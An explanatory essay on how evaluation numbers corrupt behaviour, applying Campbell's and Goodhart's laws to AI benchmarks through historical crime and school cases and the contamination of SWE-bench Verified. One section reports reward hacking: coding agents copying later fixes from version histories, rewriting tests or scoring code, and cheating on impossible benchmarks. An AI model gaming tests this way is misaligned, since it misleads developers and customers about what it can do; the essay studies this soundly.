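# How evaluation numbers change the behaviour of the people who build and test AI

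## Campbell's law and who does the corrupting

Campbell's law is the claim that the more a decision depends on a number, the more people will distort the number to get the decision they want, and the more the work it measures will suffer. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, made the claim in 1976 in a paper on how governments could tell whether their programmes worked. Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) now depend on numbers too. Companies announce new models with test scores, customers compare the scores, and companies use some scores to help decide whether to release a model.

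Campbell's law, which people often quote only in part, comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which a journal reprinted in 2011. Campbell wrote that "the more" people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the likelier it is to damage the very activity that people use it to track. An indicator is a number that people take to stand for something harder to observe, as a crime rate stands for crime. Corruption pressure is the incentive to change the number, honestly or not, because decisions depend on it. Campbell called the sentence "two laws", vouched for them only in the United States, and admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

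One of the two laws describes corruption of the indicator, in which the number stops tracking what it stood for. The other describes distortion of the process, in which the activity itself changes for the worse. English hospitals provided examples of both in the 2000s, after the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts the findings of an earlier study. Some hospitals put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, which improved the record without improving conditions for patients. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency department. Waiting times there may have fallen, in which case the number was accurate but the surgical patients were worse off. Official figures showed 90 per cent of patients being seen within four hours, while only 69 per cent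 of patients in a survey said they had been. Patients may misremember a wait, so manipulation need not account for the whole gap.

The two kinds of damage can also occur separately in AI. A company that withholds a bad test result distorts the public record but doesn't change its model. If its engineers instead spend months training the model on one test's style of question, they change the work as well as the record, and may neglect something more useful.

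### Benchmarks and the people around them

A model learns from a training set, a body of text, code or other data. Developers check what it has learned with a test set, a group of questions that should not appear in the training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, scores models on fixing bugs in real software projects. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Some leaderboards use votes instead of an answer key. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and these votes determine the ranking.

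Several groups influence these numbers. Developers, who mostly work at companies the field calls laboratories, choose the training data and which results to publish. Raters, also called annotators, label data or judge models' answers for pay. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. Leaderboard operators decide which models to admit and under what rules, and what to show the public. These groups stand to gain very different things from a number, such as continued work for a rater or publicity for a laboratory.

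### Goodhart, Strathern and the ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is a better-known relative of Campbell's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was talking about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation each picked the measure of the money supply that had followed national income most steadily and tried to use it to guide policy. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were often in the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a blog, Goodhart recalls the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

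The version most people know came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That sentence covers only how the measure deteriorates. The paper also discusses what auditing does to a university, and its warning that audit has a life of its own "that jeopardizes the life it audits" is much closer to Campbell's point about the process.

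According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Campbell saw people trying to exploit a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference that stopped working when the rules changed. The two ideas have since converged. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (2023), Hennessy and Goodhart himself model people who manipulate the data that a prediction system uses.

For AI it helps to know by which route a score went wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but can see only a proxy for it, M, and so selects whatever has a high M. They describe four ways in which this can fail:

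- **Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects high scores also selects lucky ones. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores ten points above the average is, on average, only five points better than the average. No measure short of a perfect one escapes this.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range and loses it at the extremes, like a wind gauge in a storm stronger than its makers designed it for.
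- **Causal.** The regulator's own action breaks the link. Someone who raises pupils' grades directly has taught them nothing.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody else, with other goals, takes advantage of the regulator's reliance on the proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in the adversarial group. In their model, the regulator's score is M<sub>R</sub> = G<sub>R</sub> + X, where X is the part of the score unrelated to the regulator's goal, G<sub>R</sub>. The agent knows which score the regulator uses and selects for M<sub>A</sub> = G<sub>A</sub> × X, its own goal multiplied by the same X. Suppose the regulator is a customer who buys from among the top scorers, the agent is a company with several versions of a model it might sell, and X is a version's familiarity with a benchmark's style of question. The company offers versions that are both profitable and familiar with the test. The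 customer prefers high scorers, which tend to have a large X, and so picks the versions the company wanted to sell. If X averages zero, the agent's measure is uncorrelated with its goal across all possible versions, and a correlation appears only among the high scorers that the customer keeps.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" uses a separate label, the cobra effect, for cases where the regulator creates the incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Campbell did not make this distinction, and his examples include teaching contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains. A red-teamer paid for each successful attack resembles the cobra breeders, while a laboratory seeking a place on a leaderboard that pays it nothing fits the paper's narrower sense of Campbell's law. Campbell's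 own wording covers both cases, which makes it more useful for AI, where both kinds of people may work on the same model.

### When the model cheats and when people do

Two hypothetical coding models can each repair 60 of a benchmark's 100 bugs, but both have an inflated published score of 75.

In one case, the model searched the project's version history during the test, found repairs that human programmers had made later, and copied fifteen of them. This is reward hacking, in which a model itself finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported in late 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had discovered agents searching version histories in this way, and that the evaluation organisation METR had seen models rewrite the tests or the scoring code. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common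 benchmarks, so that any apparent success pointed to cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

In the other case, the model took the test straightforwardly, but its developers had either contaminated the training set with fifteen of the benchmark's bugs or run the test several times, got 60 on most runs and 75 on one, and published the 75.

A customer who relies on the 75 is equally misled either way. NIST is concerned with whether an evaluation measures what it should, so it defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. Campbell's law, however, is a claim about how people respond when decisions depend on a number, so only the developers' conduct counts as evidence for it. A model may copy repairs from a version history even on a benchmark that no customer has heard of. Blocking access to the history closes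 that loophole but doesn't change a laboratory's reasons for wanting a high score.

Thomas and Uminsky draw much the same boundary. They reserve the term "reward hacking" for an algorithm's own behaviour, such as that of a Go-playing program that learned to pass forever once its programmers allowed passing, and concentrate on systems where people and algorithms both play a part. But if developers notice a loophole, see that it raises the score and decide to leave it open, they have made a human choice under pressure, and Campbell's law applies as well.

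### Why nobody has to lie

The corruption described by Campbell's law can be fraud, but it doesn't have to be. Manheim observes that employees almost always study the system that measures them and work around its purpose "intentionally or unintentionally". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes an AI version in which developers select training examples that closely resemble a benchmark's questions, with an effect similar to memorising them. A developer can do this in good faith, believing that the benchmark represents the skill and that practice on similar material is good teaching. A team may also look hard for mistakes in its method when a score is disappointing, but stop looking once it is happy with the score. This pushes the published score upwards even if every correction is legitimate.

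Selection can corrupt a proxy even where nobody adjusts anything on purpose. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated competitors whose ways of working each serve the real goal to some degree and the proxy to some degree. In each round the competitors adjust their effort, those with low proxy scores risk elimination, and copies of the winners, with small random changes, take the empty places. Ways of working that raise proxy scores become more common because the competitors using them survive. Corruption then settles at a level that depends on how much the proxy reveals about the goal and how much the competitors care about the goal for its own sake. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but establishing whether laboratories behave like Braganza's competitors would take evidence from the laboratories themselves.

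In the same work, Braganza treats the goal and the proxy as two directions and defines the information in the proxy as the cosine of the angle between them. At 0 degrees the information is 1, and pursuing the proxy is the same as pursuing the goal. At 90 degrees the information is 0 and pursuing the proxy achieves nothing, while beyond 90 degrees it does harm. Braganza presumes that most proxies lie below 90 degrees. If so, a team that cares only about its rank on a coding benchmark will probably still build a model that writes somewhat better code.

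### Four questions for an alleged case

Accusations of gaming are common in AI and the evidence behind them is uneven. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Did decisions come to depend on the number?
2. Did people change what they did?
3. Did the number move?
4. Did the thing measured fail to move with it?

**Dependence on the number** is easier to assert for AI in general than to demonstrate. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) starts from the premise that leaderboards decide which models people trust, buy and build on, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes benchmarks turning from researchers' shared tools into instruments of ranking, publicity and deployment. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption, but the same correlation would appear if customers were good at recognising better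 models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) repeats reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which they would be unlikely to do if nobody consulted the scores. Campbell's phrase "the more" also implies that an obscure benchmark should suffer less than one that features in every product announcement.

Corruption differs from bad luck because it involves a change in conduct. The top model on any noisy leaderboard will tend to do worse afterwards, even if everyone involved behaved perfectly, because selecting the highest score partly selects for luck. A gap between score and performance therefore proves little about corruption without evidence of what people did, such as a training record, a log of submissions or an admission.

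Showing that a number has moved takes at least two readings, so the English hospitals' 90 per cent cannot show a rise on its own. Attempts to raise a score can also fail. If a laboratory trains a model on questions that resemble a test's and the score does not improve, there was pressure on the number but it was not corrupted.

**Whether the thing measured improved along with the number** is usually the hardest point to establish, because it takes another measure that nobody had reason to distort. For the hospitals, that measure was the patients' survey. For a model, it is a set of new questions written after its training ended. AI models do improve quickly, so a gain is seldom entirely real or entirely false. If a model gains fifteen points on the old questions and ten on new ones of equal difficulty, about two-thirds of the gain is real.

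A clear yes to all four questions would show that the indicator had been corrupted, but not whether the process had been harmed, because the harm can occur in something the indicator doesn't measure. For example, the emergency departments' waiting times did not reflect the cancelled operations.

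## How good was Campbell's own evidence?

Campbell supported the law with seven cases from elections, policing, an employment office, schools, Soviet factories and the Vietnam War. He called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal", which fits six of the cases. The seventh rests on a statistical study of crime figures in Washington, D.C., and Campbell drew a stronger conclusion from it than the two researchers who carried it out did.

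### Six anecdotes

Only the Chicago case compares a heavily used number with a rarely used one, so it bears most directly on the words "the more" in Campbell's law. Officials in Chicago guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions, while the census had few. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, so people had reasons to corrupt the count, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. He offered no estimate of false votes, and he conceded that census takers missed some young Black men. The comparison therefore shows which number people trusted, but not necessarily which was more accurate.

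The census is also an awkward example of an unused number. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), Campbell was encouraged that the United States could run a census that took seats in Congress away from some states, and could publish unemployment and cost-of-living figures that embarrassed the government of the day. His 1976 paper describes the census and the cost-of-living index as "relatively immune to distortion". Yet people made decisions with these numbers. Campbell wanted researchers to find out what protected them, but he didn't treat them as evidence against his law. They are at least evidence that heavy use doesn't always bring visible corruption.

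Police clearance rates illustrate both halves of the law. A clearance rate is the share of recorded crimes that the police have solved, and in some places a low one brought pressure from administrators and the public. Campbell took the example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who described the police response in 1966. Officers failed to record some complaints, or held them back until somebody had solved the crime. They also made deals in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to old, unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

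A made-up example shows how well this works. A department that records 200 burglaries and solves 40 has a clearance rate of 20 per cent. If officers leave 50 unsolved complaints off the books, the rate rises to 27 per cent. If a burglar they have already caught then confesses to 20 of the recorded burglaries that are still unsolved, it reaches 40 per cent without a new arrest. Nobody outside the police kept a record of complaints, so nobody could count how many were left off the books.

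The employment office case comes from another sociologist, Peter Blau. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff rushed the interviews and placed people badly. When managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Under either rating, the totals may have been correct while the service got worse. Campbell reported no figures for either effect.

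In Texarkana, private contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons to teach children who had fallen behind at school. They were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that they were producing what had been agreed, a higher score on that test. This is the strongest of the six anecdotes, because the incentive was written into the contract and an outsider discovered what the contractors were doing. Campbell doesn't say how far the scores rose or what the children learned. He also repeats stories from similar programmes, such as testers holding down scores on the first test so that the later gain would look bigger, but he calls these rumours.

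Soviet factory managers worked to production quotas. If planners set the quota by the value of output, a factory would make a single product to avoid stopping to change its tools. If they set it by weight, the factory made its heaviest item, such as the largest nails, and if they set it by number, it made the smallest nails. Each measure had been a useful summary of output before it became a target. Campbell relied on two books that reviewed an extensive Soviet literature on the problem, so the case rests on more than the nail example. But he named no factory or year and gave no quantities. He used the case to suggest that the problem might be universal, although he had vouched for his laws only in the United States.

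Early in the Vietnam War, the American and South Vietnamese militaries issued estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could verify and that were too large to believe. To fix this, the Americans switched to counting only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. Senior officers judged individual units by this count, and field commanders came under pressure to produce bodies. Because guerrillas could be of either sex and of many ages, soldiers had much freedom in deciding whom to count.

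Campbell went further and blamed the count for the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. Lieutenant William Calley, he wrote, was "merely engaged in getting bodies to count". The pressure on units is believable, but Campbell cited nothing to support this account of Calley's motives, so the link to My Lai is conjecture. In many wars, soldiers who had no weekly effectiveness report to fill in have massacred civilians out of revenge or under orders.

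### The $50 line in Washington

When Richard Nixon ran for president in 1968, he proposed making Washington a national laboratory for fighting crime, since the federal government had great authority there. The public would judge the experiment by the crime index of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), a simple total of seven kinds of crime known to the police. A theft entered the index only if the goods were worth $50 or more, and it then counted as much as a murder. The police estimated the goods' value, usually without seeing them, because the thief had them.

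Jerry Wilson became Washington's police chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. Recorded index crimes fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970, and in the first half of 1971 they were 17 per cent lower than a year earlier. A newspaper reporter, Patrick Collins, then found thefts that the police had valued at roughly $49, though for some of them the insurer had paid several hundred dollars more. The police answered that valuation had always been inexact, so a handful of errors were not evidence of recent misconduct.

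Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, saw that the dispute turned on whether undervaluation had increased. They compared the monthly number of thefts of $50 or more ("major" thefts) with the number below $50 ("minor" thefts). Thieves' habits change slowly, so the two numbers ought to rise and fall roughly together, with inflation gradually pushing more thefts over the line. In Washington they had moved together since at least January 1962. The two researchers then fitted one straight line to the 26 months up to Wilson's appointment and another to the 22 months after it:

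- **July 1967 to August 1969:** minor thefts = 422 + 1.242 × major thefts
- **September 1969 to June 1971:** minor thefts = 1,584 + 0.306 × major thefts

Before Wilson, a month with 100 extra major thefts typically had about 124 extra minor ones, and major thefts accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in minor thefts. Afterwards, such a month had about 31 extra minor thefts, and major thefts accounted for less than 9 per cent of the variation, so weak a relation that it could have been chance.

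A Chow test checks whether such a break is bigger than random variation would produce. It compares the errors left by one line through all the months with the errors left by two separate lines. If E is the sum of squared errors for the single line, and E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> are the sums for the separate lines, then

F = [(E − E<sub>1</sub> − E<sub>2</sub>) / 2] ÷ [(E<sub>1</sub> + E<sub>2</sub>) / 44]

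The 2 is the number of extra coefficients a second line needs, and the 44 is the 48 months minus the four coefficients in the two lines. If nothing had changed, F would usually be close to 1 and would exceed about 5 less than once in a hundred times. Seidman and Couzens got 86.35, which means the single line left nearly five times as much squared error as the two separate lines.

That figure exaggerates the certainty, as Seidman and Couzens partly admit. The test requires the error in one month to be unrelated to the error in the next. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which checks this, should be close to 2, but it was 1.18 for the earlier line and 0.74 for the later one. Seidman and Couzens call these values unacceptable. Errors tended to persist from month to month, so the 48 months contained less independent evidence than the test requires. The break is still obvious on their graph, and they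 present the statistics mainly as confirmation of it.

A real break could also have an innocent cause, and the police soon offered one. Officers had often recorded petty thefts, especially those of $5 or less, in station-house complaint books, alongside dog bites and other civil matters, and these entries never reached the central records. In November 1969 Wilson ordered an end to the books, and stations gradually phased them out. Minor thefts would then have appeared to increase even if every valuation was honest.

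This was a good explanation because it predicted much the same pattern at much the same time. But it also implied that the pattern should largely disappear if Seidman and Couzens removed the smallest thefts. They obtained the figures for thefts under $5 and subtracted them. The remaining series, thefts between $5 and $50, had a correlation of 0.989 with the original, and its relation to major thefts still broke down, though perhaps somewhat later. Some thefts above $5 may also have gone into the complaint books, so the re-test weakens the police's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

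In an audit, the consulting firm Ernst & Ernst sampled 440 thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65 and estimated what the goods had really been worth. The auditors found 74 errors, of which 64 made the theft look less serious and 9 made it look more serious. Carelessness alone should have produced a more even split. However, the auditors could contact victims in the final year, and victims had reason to exaggerate their losses, which could explain some of the imbalance.

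The audit can't show that undervaluation increased under Wilson, because it began in July 1969, only a month before his appointment. The auditors found 18 errors that made thefts look less serious in the first year, 11 in the second and 35 in the third. By the third year, police reports included the victim's valuation as well as the officer's, which gave the auditors more to check, so the rise may only reflect better detection.

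### "At least part" or "main effect"

Seidman and Couzens concluded that downgrading explained "at least part" of the fall in recorded crime. Two years later, Campbell wrote that Nixon's crackdown had "as its main effect the corruption of crime-rate indicators" and that this seemed well documented. He cited an earlier version of their study and two magazine articles, one about Baltimore.

The yearly totals give Campbell some support for the first year. The index fell by 2,918 crimes between 1969 and 1970, and major thefts fell by 2,094, equal to 72 per cent of that drop. If most of the missing thefts had been recorded as worth less than $50, "main effect" would fairly describe the change in the index.

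It fits the next period less well. Between the first half of 1970 and the first half of 1971 the index fell by 5,123. Major thefts accounted for only 31 per cent of the fall, burglaries for rather more than two-fifths, and car thefts, which Seidman and Couzens didn't test, for 23 per cent.

Their two lines also give a rough estimate of how many thefts the police might have downgraded. In the first half of 1971 the police recorded about 634 major thefts a month. At that level the old line predicts about 1,210 minor thefts and the new line about 1,780. Reclassifying some 250 thefts a month from minor to major would restore the old relation and bring major thefts almost back to their level of a year earlier. So downgrading on a plausible scale could explain nearly all of the fall in major thefts, but it would leave most of the fall in the index unexplained.

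Much therefore depends on burglary. An officer can downgrade a burglary by ignoring the break-in and recording an ordinary theft, and a low valuation then keeps it out of the index. Seidman and Couzens found that burglaries had tracked major thefts fairly closely after Wilson's appointment. They had already concluded that the police were downgrading major thefts, so they inferred the same about burglaries. But the two would also have fallen together if both crimes had really become less common. They acknowledge that the same test couldn't settle anything about robbery.

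Crime may really have fallen. The police force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 in September 1970, and the city's new drug treatment programme went from 10 patients to more than 2,300 in about a year. Seidman and Couzens set out to test the record-keeping and did not estimate the effect of these measures on crime. They also thought nobody could say precisely what the figures would have been without the pressure. Their evidence supports "at least part", but not Campbell's "main effect".

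Seidman and Couzens looked less closely at 29 other cities. They found a similar pattern in Baltimore, where patrolmen had told a newspaper that they had orders to downgrade reports. Five other cities showed it for some months. Most cities showed no such pattern, although crime was a national political issue. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the method detects only changes in practice. A department that had undervalued thefts at a steady rate for ten years would have looked normal.

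Some crimes are also much easier to reclassify than others. Campbell had pointed this out in 1969 with figures from Chicago, where a new police chief, Orlando Wilson (a different Wilson), reformed the record-keeping. Recorded thefts under $50 rose sharply, while the number of murders barely changed.

### The same police department in 2026

More than fifty years later, Washington's police are again facing accusations of downgrading crimes. One set appears in the House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025), a press release that summarises a longer staff report. The Republican-led committee opened its investigation in August 2025, after a Republican president had taken control of the city's police that month. According to the committee, the commanders of all seven patrol districts and one suspended former commander testified that the police chief, Pamela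 Smith, had pressed them to lower the published crime figures, partly by making more use of lesser charges that aren't counted in those figures. Democratic staff on the committee published a report five days later arguing that crime really had fallen.

*Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026) reports that the federal prosecutor's office also found many crimes misclassified in ways that made the rates look lower. Investigators found no grounds for criminal charges. The police department put 13 officers on leave during its own inquiry.

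The D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined the opportunity for manipulation in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). It reported that the department closed its independent unit for reviewing crime reports in about 2013 and never replaced it. Authorised users of the current records system could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval and without telling the officer who wrote it. The inspectors did not try to establish whether past figures were wrong. Their findings and the commanders' testimony make manipulation easier to believe, but neither shows how much of the recorded fall in crime was real.

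### Teachers who changed the answers

Schools have since provided much better evidence for Campbell's law than he had in 1976. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers in Chicago who had cheated on their pupils' behalf. From 1996, low scores on a multiple-choice test could put a school in the city on probation or make a pupil repeat a year.

Jacob and Levitt had pupils' answers to individual questions and looked for two signs of cheating in the same classroom. One was a large jump in scores that faded the following year, as it would if the pupils had not learned the material. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving an identical run of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. An excellent teacher might produce a large jump, and an odd pattern might occur by chance, but the two should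 seldom occur together without cheating. From this, they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

They also found that cheating became more common in low-achieving classrooms after the test began to carry consequences. This is close to a direct test of Campbell's claim that the more an indicator is used for decisions, the more subject it is to corruption.

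In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method. It re-tested more than a hundred classes under supervision, so that teachers couldn't touch the answer sheets. Scores fell by an average of more than a full school year's progress in the classes under suspicion, but held up in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. The Washington study had no second measurement of the same thing by people with no reason to inflate it.

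The method catches only fairly blatant cheating, so 4 to 5 per cent is a minimum. The figure also excludes other ways teachers responded to the test, such as spending the spring drilling pupils on likely questions. In a large majority of classrooms, Jacob and Levitt found no sign of altered answers.

### Targets that raised learning

Pressure on a number can also improve what it measures. No Child Left Behind, a federal law that took effect in 2002, required American states to test pupils every year and imposed consequences on schools that fell short. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, the same Jacob who had studied cheating in Chicago, examined whether pupils learned more because of the law.

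Dee and Jacob used scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that samples of pupils take and that has no consequences for their schools. Rising scores on the states' own tests would have proved little, because schools were under pressure to raise them. Some states had already held schools accountable for test results before 2002. The new law changed less in those states, so Dee and Jacob used them as a comparison group. If the law improved learning, scores should have risen above their earlier trend by more in the states that were new to accountability.

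By 2007 the law had raised the average fourth-grade mathematics score by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved somewhat, especially among low achievers. There was no detectable gain in fourth-grade reading.

This study also has weaknesses. Its result holds only if both groups of states would have continued on their earlier trends without the law, which nobody can observe. A gain in mathematics also isn't evidence of gains in subjects outside the tests. Dee, Jacob and Nathaniel Schwartz later found that the law had shifted teaching time towards mathematics and reading, which leaves less time for everything else unless the school day gets longer. That shift may be worthwhile, but it is the kind of change in the activity itself that Campbell warned about.

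The findings on cheating and on learning are compatible, since some teachers under pressure altered answer sheets while others taught more mathematics. Both fit Campbell's claim, which is that heavy use of a measure makes corruption more likely, not that a target can never do any good. Strathern's sentence about a measure that becomes a target allows no exceptions, and the mathematics results count against it as a universal rule.

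### The cases graded

The table applies the previous section's four questions to each case.

| Case | Did decisions depend on the number? | Did people change what they did? | Did the number move? | Did the thing measured fail to move with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago votes | Yes | Suspected; no acts described | Not shown | Not shown |
| Police clearance rates | Yes | Yes, by Skolnick's account | Probably; no figures | Probably; many confessions seemed false |
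| Employment office | Yes, for staff ratings | Yes, by Blau's account | Not shown | Probably; interviews and placements got worse |
| Texarkana contracts | Yes, for pay | Yes; an outside evaluator caught it | Not reported | Not measured |
| Soviet quotas | Yes | Yes, according to a large literature | Not reported | Probably; factories made unneeded goods |
| Vietnam body counts | Yes, for judging units | Plausible; the link to My Lai is conjecture | Not shown | Not shown |
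| Washington crime index, 1969–71 | Yes | Probably | Yes, it fell | In part; how much is unknown |
| Washington crime figures, 2015–25 | Yes | Commanders say so; disputed | Yes, according to prosecutors | Disputed |
| Chicago answer sheets | Yes, especially from 1996 | Yes, in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year | Yes | Yes, in the suspected classes; a re-test confirmed it |
| No Child Left Behind | Yes | Yes; teaching time shifted | Not tested on the states' own exams | No for fourth-grade mathematics, which improved; reading showed no clear gain |

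## Training models towards the test

A developer can train a model on a benchmark's answers, much as the contractors in Texarkana taught children the answers to a test. A model can also learn the answers without anyone intending it, and a developer can train a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. All three raise the score, but they change the model in different ways, and a check that detects one can miss another.

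### From leaked answers to legitimate practice

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, often happens by accident. Developers collect more text from the web than anyone could read, and it can include benchmark questions and solutions that people have posted. Many developers delete any text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss paraphrased questions.

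A simple calculation shows what memorised answers do to a score. Suppose a model would solve a share p of a benchmark's questions unaided, and has memorised the answers to a random share c of them. Memory helps only with questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, so

inflation = c × (1 − p)

If a model would solve 60 per cent of the test items unaided and has memorised a fifth of the answers, its score rises by 8 points, to 68. A model that would solve 95 per cent gains only 1 point from the same leak. The same arithmetic applies to deliberate training on test items, except that the developer chooses the share of answers memorised, c, and can raise it to 1.

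Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, even if the training data contain none of its questions. They did not regard it as misconduct. For example, a developer preparing for a benchmark of arithmetic word problems might write 100,000 new ones and train a model on those. The model would probably get better at word problems it had never seen, so its higher score would reflect a real gain in that skill. But customers who took the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning in general would overestimate the improvement.

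Some researchers describe this practice openly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing training documents that resemble benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too much computing, so the researchers trained a small, fast classifier to recognise the most similar tenth, and by default they kept only the top tenth of the text. Developers can also prepare models for a vote-based leaderboard by training them on conversations from Arena.

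Outsiders can seldom tell which of these things a company has done, because leading developers keep their training data private. *The Benchmark Trap* gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and the two agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to train on them, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did.

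### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case of contamination involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks. Each task comes from a bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model is given the bug report and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and filtered out faulty ones.

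In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), describes one defect that raises scores and another that lowers them.

Bad tests lower scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Some tests required a detail missing from the task description, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, which left little room for further honest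 improvement.

Remembering the tasks raises models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task after seeing only its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

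OpenAI did not estimate the inflation in points. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, which is a rough estimate of the inflation for GPT-5.2. The true figure could be lower, because the model may have guessed some of the missing details, or higher, because memory may also have helped it on tasks with fair tests.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software work, which goes further than its evidence. The audit shows that models had memorised some answers, but not that newer models had memorised more than older ones, which would be needed to explain a rising score. It also contains no sign that anyone deliberately put the tasks into training. The fixes were in public code that many developers train on, so the contamination could have happened even if nobody had cared about the score. The benchmark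 is therefore a weak example of Campbell's law, even though its scores had clearly stopped tracking what they stood for.

Other evaluators share some of the doubts. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks but labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI moved to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory.

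### A contest in which practice pays

Deliberate practice costs money, so a company will pay for it only if a higher place is worth more than the practice. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, turned this into a mathematical game. The operator of a leaderboard moves first by choosing how to test the models. The developers then decide, all at once, how much benchmark-specific training to give their own models after the main training run. Each developer's payoff is

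payoff = R<sub>rank</sub> − c(e)

where R<sub>rank</sub> is the reward for the place the model reaches, e is the amount of practice and c(e) is its cost. The model's score depends on its underlying quality, which nobody can observe directly, and on its total practice. A better model scores higher after the same practice, and returns diminish as practice increases. A weaker model also doesn't find it any easier to catch up at higher scores.

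The game has a stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, if no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Chen and colleagues proved that the only possible stable outcome is one in which nobody practises. The developer in last place gains nothing from practice that fails to lift it a place, so it stops. The developer just above is then safe without practice and stops too, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the ranking. But this outcome is stable only if overtaking the next model always costs at least as much as the extra reward. If it costs less anywhere in the ranking, there is no stable outcome:

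c(practice needed to overtake) < R<sub>rank above</sub> − R<sub>own rank</sub>

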